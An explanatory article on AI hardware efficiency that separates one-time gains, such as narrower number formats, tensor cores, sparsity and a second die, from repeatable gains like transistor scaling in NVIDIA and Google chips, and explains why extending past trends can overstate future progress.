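# One-time and repeatable gains in AI hardware efficiency, and how forecasts should treat them

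## What is the difference between a one-time and a repeatable hardware gain?

An AI chip is a processor that mainly multiplies matrices, the grids of numbers that hold a neural network's learned weights and the data flowing through it. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, and NVIDIA sells the great majority of the GPUs used in data centres. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory, and a GPU fits much the same description.

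The speed of AI chips is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part (FLOP) that a chip performs per second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by about 62% a year between 2007 and 2025. Growth like this comes from two kinds of improvement. A one-time gain, such as storing each number in fewer bits, has a known ceiling, and engineers cannot repeat it. A repeatable gain comes from a process that has repeatedly delivered similar percentage improvements and has no near ceiling, as the shrinking of transistors has done for decades. The two kinds of gain look the same on a chart while both are under way.

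### Bits, circuits and energy

A chip stores each number as a row of bits, and the number format sets the number of bits and what each one does. A floating-point number has one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can cover, and several for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 5 and 10. BF16, which Google devised for neural networks, has 8 and 7, so it has the same range as FP32 but fewer significant digits. FP8 and FP4 use even fewer bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits.

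Neural networks work well with fewer digits, which saves a lot of chip area and energy. The area of a multiplier grows with the square of the mantissa width because, as in long multiplication, every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth of the size of an FP32 one. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, listed the energy per multiplication on an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process as 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for FP32, 1.1 for FP16 and 0.2 for an 8-bit integer.

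Moving a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. On Dally's list, reading one 32-bit value from main memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times the energy of the FP32 multiplication. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives newer figures of about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation and about 5 picojoules per bit for a memory access, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips reduce this overhead by reusing each number many times after fetching it, but a format with half the bits also halves the memory traffic.

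Halving the width of a number format usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA's B200 runs at 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16, 4,500 in FP8 and 9,000 in FP4, according to *NVIDIA B200*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to an exception, NVIDIA's B300, which is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

### Four measures of the same chip

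Peak performance is a chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, as stated by its manufacturer. Price-performance is computation per dollar of hardware, and energy efficiency is computation per joule. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real job achieves. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts utilisation in training at 20% to 70%.

Memory explains much of the shortfall. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* compares two times: the operations in a job divided by the chip's peak rate, and the bytes it must move divided by the memory bandwidth. The job takes at least the longer of the two, even if the chip computes and moves data at the same time. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 10^15 BF16 operations and reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it needs nearly 300 operations per byte to run at full speed. A large matrix multiplication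 reaches that ratio if the chip processes about 300 tokens (pieces of text) together. The dot product of two long lists of numbers requires only about half an operation per byte. Switching from 16 bits to 8 hardly changes the number of tokens the matrix multiplication needs, since the peak rate doubles while the bytes halve.

Real models mix both sorts of work. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues profiled one layer of BERT, a Google language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Most of the remaining time went to small steps, such as rescaling values, that do little arithmetic on each number they load, so faster multipliers don't speed them up.

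The four measures need not improve together. Across all the NVIDIA datacentre GPUs in their dataset, Del Sozzo and colleagues found the following trends, leaving sparsity aside:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 performance per chip | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Peak FP16 performance per watt | about 55% | 1.6 years |
| Peak FP16 performance per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
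| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | about 15 years |

Speed per chip rose 62% a year, but speed per dollar rose only 41% because chips became more expensive. The ranking of measures by growth rate also varies. Epoch AI measured FP32 arithmetic on 47 AI chips, adjusted prices for inflation, and found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years and energy efficiency every 3.0 years, reversing the ranking. A growth rate for "AI hardware" therefore means little unless the measure and number format are specified.

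Price-performance can also change without any engineering. In a later Epoch AI dataset, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Google pays close to production cost while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's margin. If that margin shrank, price-performance would rise, but only until the margin was gone.

### Hardware efficiency inside effective compute

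Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Written out:

effective compute = spending on hardware × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware efficiency here means the number of operations a dollar actually delivers, which is price-performance times utilisation. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides AI progress differently, into software, chip technology and chip production. Chip production is closely linked to spending, because more money buys more computation only if factories can make more chips. Otherwise, the extra money raises the price of chips.

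Spending on AI chips has recently grown much faster than performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, purchases of the chips it tracks rose about sixteenfold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose two and a half times over the same period, on a measure that weights each operation by its bit width so that switching to a narrower number format doesn't automatically count as a gain. Together, the two factors multiplied the computing power that customers bought each quarter by about 40. That is a little over five doublings, about four from spending and one and a third from better price-performance.

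Algorithms have also improved quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, through some mix of market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Hardware that improves by 50% a year can explain only a minor part of that fall. Any slowdown in chips therefore affects only one of several factors that multiply together, and its effect on AI progress depends on how fast the others are improving.

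### The distinction as a formula

Let H(t) be hardware efficiency after t years, on whichever measure one has chosen:

H(t) = B · g^t · m₁(t) · m₂(t) · …

B is the starting level, and g is the repeatable annual factor, so g = 1.3 means 30% growth a year. Each m stands for a one-time gain. It starts at 1 and rises towards a ceiling M, the most that gain can ever contribute.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of H is ln g plus the growth rates of all the m terms. A term that has reached its ceiling adds nothing to the sum, and once every m has reached its ceiling, the growth rate returns to ln g. Efficiency then follows the path B · g^t · M₁ · M₂ · …, which is permanently higher than B · g^t by a factor equal to the product of the ceilings.

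Suppose g is 1.3, and designers cut the width of numbers from 32 bits to 4 over ten years. If each of the three halvings doubles the speed, m rises from 1 to 8, and total speed grows 60% a year, or 110-fold over the decade. If the width can't be cut further, speed grows 30% a year over the next decade, or about 14-fold. A forecaster who extended the 60% trend would predict another 110-fold gain, which is eight times too high because it counts the one-time gain again.

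The formula doesn't account for whether a particular kind of work can use a gain. Scientific simulation, for example, often needs the 64-bit format FP64, and NVIDIA's peak FP64 performance has fallen since the H100 of 2022, as the company put fewer FP64 circuits on its newest chips. The formula also leaves out any dependence between its terms. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) summarises an argument by Fuchs and Wentzlaff that specialised circuits help by making good use of the available transistors, so the gains from specialisation shrink when the number of usable transistors stagnates. In that case, a fall in g would also lower some of the ceilings.

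### A provisional sorting

Gains from smaller number formats are one-time because a 32-bit format can be halved only five times before it reaches a single bit, and models may stop working well long before the last halving. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that such improvements could continue.

The pattern of zeros that structured sparsity requires limits its speedup. NVIDIA's chips since 2020 can skip zeros if at least two in every four neighbouring values are zero, which at best doubles the speed. A sparser pattern could give a larger speedup, but only if the model can do without the additional values.

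Specialised circuits reduce the overhead of giving instructions. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs uses about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. For a single FP16 multiply-and-add, that overhead is 2,000% of the energy used for the arithmetic itself. A tensor core multiplies whole small matrices with one instruction (the first version, in 2017, did 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle), which cuts the overhead to 22%, or 16% with 8-bit integers. Removing that remaining 16% would save less than a seventh of the total energy. Dally attributes most of a thousandfold gain over ten years to number formats, complex instructions and sparsity.

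Utilisation cannot pass 100%. Ivanov and colleagues cite 30% of peak for Megatron, a heavily optimised training program of the time, so further tuning could yield at most a factor of 3.3. Such gains can still be worth having, since better software alone made NVIDIA's existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times faster on standard training tests.

Transistors, memory and packaging, by contrast, have improved repeatedly. The number of transistors on AI chips doubled about every 2.9 years in Epoch AI's 2023 data, and memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. Packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one working unit, has gone from slow links across a circuit board in the early 2010s to fast custom connections between neighbouring dies. Energy use in FP16 has also fallen, from 1.1 picojoules for a multiplication on the 45-nanometre process to about 0.15 for an operation on recent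 chips, though these figures come from different sources and are only roughly comparable. Gains from transistors, memory and packaging belong under g for now, although a sceptic can fairly object that every steady trend is a series of one-time steps.

Performance gained by using more silicon, using more power or spending more per chip belongs in neither group, because it is not a gain in efficiency. NVIDIA's first datacentre GPU, released in 2007, was rated at 171 watts, while the B300 is rated at 1,100. The company's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so Epoch AI puts the gain per dollar at 37-fold.

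The Blackwell generation of 2024 combines all of these gains in one product line. SemiAnalysis calculated that the B100 beats the H100 by 77% in FP16. The GB200, which uses the same design with liquid cooling and more power, beats the H100 by 153%, and adding narrower formats raises the total gain to as much as fourfold. The B100 also joins two dies where the H100 has one, so much of even the 77% gain comes from extra silicon.

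## How much of past progress came from one-time changes?

NVIDIA attributes only a small part of its chips' speedup to better manufacturing. In his 2023 talk, Dally compared each generation's top speed at inference (running a trained model). It rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012, using 32-bit numbers (FP32), to 4,000 trillion on the H100 of 2022, using 8-bit numbers and skipping the half of the values that were set to zero. Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors: about 16x from number formats, 12.5x from complex instructions (tensor cores and their forerunners), 2.5x from the manufacturing process and 2x from structured sparsity.

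Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms, which means counting doublings. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Formats supplied 4 of them, complex instructions 3.6, the process 1.3 and sparsity 1. Formats, complex instructions and sparsity all have a ceiling, and together they account for 87% of the progress measured this way.

A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the list to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The step to FP4 raised the format factor to 32x, and newer manufacturing raised the process factor to 3x. Dally also added a factor of 2 for die size, because the B200 joins two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) said "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the two dies as one GPU.

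| Source of gain | K20X to H100, ten years | Share of logarithm | K20X to B200, twelve years | Share of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 40% | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% | 12.5x | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | 13% |
| Structured sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | 8% |
| Second die | none | none | 2x | 8% |
| Product | 1,000x | 100% | 4,800x | 100% |

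Total speed in the longer series doubled about once a year. The process factor alone was 3x over twelve years, or less than 10% a year.

### How firm the factors are

The process factor depends on how one measures process improvement. Dally uses performance per watt. He points out that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3 from the 28 to the 4 nanometre node, not the factor of 7 implied by the node names, which he calls "a little bit made up".

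Manufacturing's share is larger if measured by transistor count. Epoch AI found that the count doubled every 2.9 years, which comes to 11x in ten years, and little of that came from larger dies. Crediting all 11x to manufacturing would raise its share of the thousandfold gain from 13% to about 35%. Transistor count gives a higher share than performance per watt because smaller transistors no longer use proportionally less power, so a chip can hold many more of them than its power limit lets it run at full speed. Performance per watt is a suitable measure for a data centre short of electricity, but transistor count better reflects what chip designers had to work with.

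The format factor is also open to dispute. Dally's 16x for going from 32 bits to 8 is based on the energy of multiplication, which falls to about a quarter each time the width halves. On a chip, though, halving the width usually only doubles the speed, because wires and memory don't shrink as fast as multipliers, so going from 32 bits to 8 would give 4x. Formats would then account for 20% of the logarithm of the total gain, and complex instructions, if credited with the remaining 4x, would account for 57%. The combined share of the one-time sources would stay at 87%, so this dispute matters less to a forecaster than the one about the process.

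Part of the speedup also came from using more power. The 2024 slides give gains over the twelve years of 5,000x in speed and 1,250x in energy efficiency, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. Adding a second die doubled both speed and power. The other four factors in Dally's list multiply to 2,400x, almost twice the efficiency gain on the same slide. About a factor of 2 in speed therefore came from running each die at higher power, which the list does not include as a factor.

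The individual chips show when the gains arrived. The speeds below come from Dally's charts, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed | Gain on previous chip | Main new feature | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | | FP32 baseline | 28 nm |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7x | more FP32 throughput | 28 nm |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1x | FP16 | 16 nm |
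| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9x | tensor cores | 16 nm |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1x | INT8 in tensor cores | 16 nm |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8x | structured sparsity | 7 nm |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2x | FP8 | 5 nm |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 5.0x | FP4 and a second die | 4 nm |

Speed rose twelvefold in the two years between the P100 and the Q8000, while NVIDIA stayed on the same process node. Chip area and clock speed also varied, but this is about the closest available comparison with manufacturing held constant.

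The step from the A100 to the H100 was quite different. FP8 was new, but the A100 could already run 8-bit integers and skip zeros, so narrower numbers contributed nothing to the 3.2x speedup. Much of the speedup came from higher power. The A100 draws 400 watts, according to an earlier set of slides hosted by the machine-learning conference MLSys, and the H100 draws 700. Speed per watt rose by about 1.8x in two years, or 35% a year.

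The B200's fivefold gain breaks down into 2x for narrower numbers, 2x for the second die and 1.25x for everything else.

These gains were not enough to meet demand. By Dally's figures, the computation needed to train a leading model grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Chips became 5,000 times faster, and developers covered the remaining factor of 2,000 by running thousands of GPUs in parallel.

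### Huang's law

The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the rapid growth of GPU performance "Huang's law" after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang's 2024 version runs from the P100, at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, to the B200 eight years later, at 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert that gain to growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Speed grew only 52% a year between the K20X and the P100, so a series that starts in 2012 averages about 100% a year. Huang's series starts in 2016, a year before tensor cores arrived.

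Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that the series is based on only five chips and mixes number formats. They call the mixing questionable for describing past progress and "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress, because bit widths cannot keep falling. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt reports that Dally is more optimistic and expects Huang's law to continue. Among the opportunities Dally names, simpler number formats and more sparsity have ceilings, but better memory and communication circuits may not have one.

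### Trends fitted to many chips

A trend fitted to many chips depends less on the choice of endpoints. Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure against release year. A line with slope β implies an annual growth rate of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / β.

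For each chip, the researchers used the fastest circuit available for a given number width, so tensor cores replace ordinary circuits in the data from 2017 on. NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speed for the earlier chips.

Peak 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, and speed per dollar grew 41%. Counting the theoretical doubling from sparsity, on the chips that support it, raises these rates to 73% and 50%. The per-dollar figures use only the 68 chips with a known launch price, and they are in nominal dollars, so the gain after inflation is slightly larger. Among 18 flagships, the fastest chip of each year, peak speed grew faster, at 69% a year, but speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly because flagship prices rose 23% a year.

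Unlike Del Sozzo and colleagues, Epoch AI separates growth in speed on ordinary circuits from the additional gains from narrower formats and tensor cores. It estimates that 16-bit speed on ordinary circuits grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its 2023 study used limited data to estimate that moving from ordinary FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gave a speedup of roughly 10x. When each chip was compared only with its own FP32 speed, the average speedup was 8x for FP16, 13x for INT8 and 18x for 4-bit integers. The H100 gained more, at 15x for FP16 and 30x for INT8.

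More recently, Epoch AI estimated speedups of 11x for FP16 on tensor cores and 13x for INT8. It attributes about half of the improvement since these features appeared to the features themselves. That is consistent with growth of 36% a year, which multiplies speed by 16 in nine years, only a little more than the 13x from switching to INT8.

| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year |
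|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | 5 | fastest format on each chip, with sparsity | 138% | not given |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, with sparsity | 102 | fastest 16-bit circuit | 73% | 50% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, without sparsity | 102 | fastest 16-bit circuit | 62% | 41% |
| Epoch AI | about 170 | 16-bit speed on ordinary circuits | 36% | 30% |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap between 62% and 36% comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI includes other manufacturers and consumer cards, while Del Sozzo and colleagues study only the product line that dominates AI data centres. But the treatment of tensor cores could explain the whole gap by itself.

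Suppose ordinary circuits improved by 36% a year from 2007 to 2025, and speed jumped once, in 2017, when tensor cores arrived. If chips are spread evenly over the 18 years, a jump of height M adds about 0.082 × ln M to the slope of the fitted line. Raising the fitted rate from 36% to 62% takes a jump of about 8.6x, which is within the 8x to 11x range Epoch AI measured. The size of the jump needed depends on the underlying rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 28% as Epoch AI's growth rate for 32-bit speed, and at that rate the jump would have to be about 18x, slightly more than the H100's 15x advantage.

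The 62% trend is called a fixed-format trend, but it therefore includes two one-time changes, the switch from FP32 to FP16 in 2016 and the arrival of tensor cores in 2017. A close fit doesn't rule out such changes. In the invented series, growth was 36% in every year but one and never 62%, yet a straight line would explain 96% of the variation, compared with 91% in the actual data.

Del Sozzo and colleagues still have a good reason to combine the circuits. Ordinary circuits and tensor cores compete for space on the chip, so more of one usually means less of the other. A trend for ordinary circuits alone would understate progress after 2017, when NVIDIA began giving chip area to tensor cores. The same tradeoff occurs between number formats. In Epoch AI's data, the B200 runs INT8 at 4,500 trillion operations per second, while its successor, Blackwell Ultra (the design of the B300), runs it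 at about 160 trillion. FP4 speed meanwhile rose from 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion. Measuring either format alone would misstate how much the chip improved.

So the combined trend better describes what buyers received, and the separate trend is a better starting point for a forecast, though probably a little low.

FP64 speed provides a rough cross-check because scientific users need all 64 bits and can't gain speed by switching to a narrower format. On GPUs with substantial FP64 hardware, it grew 40% a year, much closer to Epoch AI's rate than to 62%. The check is rough because GPUs added FP64 tensor cores in 2020, and designers have since given some of FP64's chip area to narrower formats.

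Leaving tensor cores out entirely lowers the estimate further. A study of generative AI and productivity by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues excluded them, used data on every class of GPU, and found that speed grew 23% a year.

### From the P100 to the B200

We can use Huang's two endpoints to see how much of a headline gain remains without the visible one-time changes. The B200 performs 20,000 trillion operations per second, about 1,050 times the P100's 19 trillion.

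The B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the P100 figure is for 16-bit. Each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for 4x, and sparsity accounts for another 2x. Dividing the B200 figure by 8 gives 2,500 trillion operations per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 130 times the P100's speed, or growth of 84% a year over eight years.

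That still includes the arrival of tensor cores. The V100 of 2017 already had them and reached 125 trillion operations per second in FP16. Measured from the V100, the gain is 20x in seven years, or 53% a year. The second die accounts for a factor of two, so the gain per die is 10x, or 39% a year.

The whole thousandfold gain can now be written as a product:

1,050 ≈ 4 (bits) × 2 (sparsity) × 6.6 (P100 to V100) × 2 (second die) × 10 (the rest)

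The last factor accounts for a third of the total on a log scale. Using the B200's specified 2,250 trillion operations per second instead of the rounder 2,500 hardly changes the result, which becomes 51% a year per chip and 37% per die.

Some of the tenfold gain per die could also have come from higher power. The A100 delivers 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per watt. The most efficient flagship in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data delivers 2.25 trillion per watt, which matches a B200 running at 1,000 watts. Efficiency therefore rose 2.9x in four years, or 30% a year. Speed per chip grew 64% a year over the same period, so a little under half of that growth, on a log scale, came from drawing more power.

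Several estimates of the underlying rate are now available, each with a different set of one-time gains removed.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Process contribution to performance per watt, from Dally | 2012–2024 | 10% |
| 16-bit speed per watt, A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 30% |
| 16-bit speed on ordinary circuits, from Epoch AI | 2016–2025 | 36% |
| 16-bit speed per die, V100 to B200 | 2017–2024 | 39% |

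The three higher figures agree fairly well, but they are better treated as upper estimates of the repeatable rate, because they include improvements in chip design that may also run out, such as the larger matrices that newer tensor cores handle with each instruction. The 10% figure leaves out design and is probably too low, for the reason already given about transistor counts.

The most recent completed step, from the H100 to the B200, took two years and looks weak per die. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, one B200 die is only 1.14 to 1.25 times as fast as an H100, depending on which B200 figure one uses. Performance per watt improved more, to about 1.6 times the H100's, because NVIDIA used more silicon and ran each die at lower power, about 500 watts compared with 700 for the H100. This helps buyers who are short of electricity, but a chip made of two large dies also costs more to manufacture.

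NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, runs FP4 at 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Blackwell reaches up to 10,000 trillion. Both generations use FP4 and two large compute dies, so neither a narrower format nor an extra die explains the increase. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA moved to a 3-nanometre process and put the input and output circuits on separate pieces of silicon, which freed space for computing on the main dies. Moving those circuits is another change that NVIDIA can make only once. The inference figure may also depend on a new compression feature.

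FP4 speed is a poor guide to the general rate of progress. NVIDIA's B300, for example, raised it by half but left 8-bit speed unchanged. If Rubin, at 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, is used as the new endpoint for Huang's law, the annual growth rate falls from 138% to about 120%.

### Total processing performance

Dividing out formats by hand becomes tedious with many chips. A measure called total processing performance (TPP), which the US government devised for its export controls on AI chips, does it automatically. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

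TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-adds per second) × (bit width)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. For a floating-point chip, TPP is therefore peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. The calculation ignores sparsity, and if a chip supports several formats, the rules use the one that gives the highest value.

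The choice of number format doesn't change the TPP of most chips. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 624 trillion in 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 in the original 2022 rules. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

Measuring NVIDIA's past chips by TPP removes much of the headline growth. The K20X scores 126 (3.94 × 32), and the B200, released twelve years later, scores about 286 times as high. That is growth of 60% a year, whereas raw speed doubled every year. The B200's gain over the V100, which has a TPP of 2,000, is 18x. TPP still includes the gains from tensor cores and the second die. Dividing TPP by die area, as the export rules do to calculate "performance density", corrects for the extra silicon.

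TPP is based on the assumption that an operation's value is proportional to its bit width, so that two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation. This assumption can be wrong in three ways.

Hardware doesn't follow the rule exactly. Multipliers shrink faster than the bit width, so halving the width can more than double the speed. The B300's TPP is 36,000 in 8-bit arithmetic but 56,000 in FP4, so a TPP series that ends with the B300 includes a format gain of about 1.6x. This gain also matters for policy. The United States now lets NVIDIA sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved customers abroad. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, but in 16-bit arithmetic the ratio is only about 2.3.

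An operation's usefulness isn't proportional to its bit width either. If a model works equally well in 8 bits and 16, an 8-bit operation does the same job as a 16-bit one, and a chip that doubles its speed by halving the width serves twice as many users, yet TPP records no gain. But if the narrower format damages the model, the extra operations are worth less than TPP implies. Which of these two errors is larger depends on how far precision can fall before the model suffers.

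The measure also ignores memory bandwidth, so a job that spends its time waiting for data gains little from a higher TPP.

TPP is therefore useful for separating gains due to changes in number format from the rest of a trend, but it is a poor measure of how much AI work a chip can do.

### What separate factors cannot show

The sources of past gains depended on one another, so the factor listed for each may not be the gain it would have delivered alone. The size of each factor can also change with the order in which one counts them.

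The gain from switching to a smaller number format depends on which changes came before it. According to Dally's 2023 talk, a single multiply-and-add takes about 4.6 picojoules in FP32 and 1.5 in FP16, and fetching and decoding the instruction and its inputs adds about 30. Switching to FP16 first lowers the total from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules, a gain of only 1.1x. If the designer first introduces an instruction that performs 64 multiply-and-adds, they share the 30 picojoules, and the energy for each one in FP32 drops to about 5.1 picojoules. Switching to FP16 then lowers it to 2.0, a gain of 2.6x.

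Both routes end about 17.6 times better than the start, but the format accounts for 3% of the logarithm of the gain on the first route and 33% on the second. (The example holds the overhead fixed, although fetching narrower inputs would also save a little energy.) There is no physical reason to prefer either route, so any single percentage for formats depends on an accounting choice.

Epoch AI similarly notes, about its step of roughly 10x, that narrower formats arrived together with matrix instructions, data compression and leaner buffers, and that the H100 may be better optimised for the formats its customers use. Research and chip design also influenced each other. Researchers found that models tolerated lower precision, chip designers added circuits for it, and the faster circuits gave researchers a reason to lower precision further.

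The process factor is the hardest to isolate because tensor cores need transistors, and a designer in 2024 had many times more transistors to work with than a designer in 2012. Dally attributes a 3x improvement in performance per watt to manufacturing. But if manufacturing had stopped at 28 nanometres, the B200 would almost certainly be more than 3x slower, because two dies of the same size could not hold nearly as many tensor cores.

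All the factors also describe peak speed, which doesn't include gains from software. According to Dally's slides, H100s ran the industry's standard training tests up to 6.7 times as fast as A100s did in their first results two and a half years earlier. Software alone sped up the A100 by 2.5x. If both figures come from the same test, the new chip itself contributed about 2.7x, somewhat less than the 3.2x increase in peak 16-bit speed, and software contributed nearly as much as the chip.

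## How much more can lower precision give?

Narrower number formats were the largest item in Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain up to 2022, contributing 16x, and NVIDIA has since gone from 8 bits to 4. Getting from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. If each doubled peak speed, as a halving usually does, the two together could still give a factor of 4.

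The doubling follows from how a chip supplies its multipliers with data. If the wiring delivers the same number of bits per clock cycle and each value takes half as many bits, twice as many values arrive, and the chip can do twice as many multiplications. The multipliers shrink by more than half each time. Including the leading 1 that floating-point formats leave unwritten, FP16 has 11 significant bits, the most common form of FP8 has 4, and FP4 has 2. The number of one-bit products a multiplier needs is the square of that width, which is 121 in FP16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4, and its energy use falls roughly in proportion. The adders shrink less. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's tensor cores take 4-bit inputs but deliver the final sum in FP32.

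### Format by format, from Hopper to Rubin

The peak rates of recent NVIDIA chips mostly follow the doubling rule. They are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| Chip | Generation | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Narrowest format relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | none | 2x |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 4x |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | about 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 6.2x |

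The B300 is the exception, with an FP4 rate about 3.1 times its FP8 rate. Small multipliers leave spare area on the chip, and NVIDIA probably gained more by removing most of the INT8 circuits, but neither source of area can be used again.

In the same number format, the B200 is little more than twice as fast as the H100, mostly because of its second die. When each chip uses its narrowest format, the B200 is 4.5x as fast as the H100 and the B300 is 7x as fast. Rubin has no format below FP4, so its FP4 gains over the B300 (2.5x for training and 3.6x for inference) have to come from something other than lower precision.

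### How a 4-bit number works

FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Two of its sixteen codes stand for zero, so it can represent fifteen values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the format to a ruler with very few marks. The numbers in a neural network span a much wider range than these values do, so the chip divides them into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block to fit FP4's range to the numbers in it.

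The two main 4-bit formats differ in their scale factors. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 gives each block of 16 values an FP8 scale, which can also take values between powers of two, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

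Suppose the largest value in a block is 9. NVFP4 can set the scale to 1.5 and store the value exactly, as 6 × 1.5. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 2, which makes the scaled value 4.5. This rounds to 4, the nearest available value, so the chip reads the number back as 8, and the available value 6 goes unused. Both formats also round small values to zero, with a cutoff of 0.375 in NVFP4 and 0.5 in MXFP4.

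The choice between the 4-bit formats NVFP4 and MXFP4 affects training. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format and compared its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, with that of a BF16 version. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

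### Training in 4 bits

Even a "4-bit" training run uses higher precision for many of its operations. NVIDIA's recipe uses FP4 only for the inputs to the matrix multiplications in linear layers, which multiply the data by learned weights. Each linear layer needs three of these multiplications per training step. One computes the layer's output (the forward pass), and the other two compute the gradients, which show how to change the weights (the backward pass). Attention, normalisation and the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back stay in BF16 or FP32. So does a master copy of the weights, because a typical update is far too small to move a weight from one of FP4's fifteen values to the next.

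Three further techniques limit the damage from rounding. NVIDIA rounds gradients up or down at random, so that 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time, and the average is still 2.25. It mixes the values in a block before computing the weight gradients, so that one very large value doesn't make its neighbours round to zero. It also uses one scale for each square block of weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.

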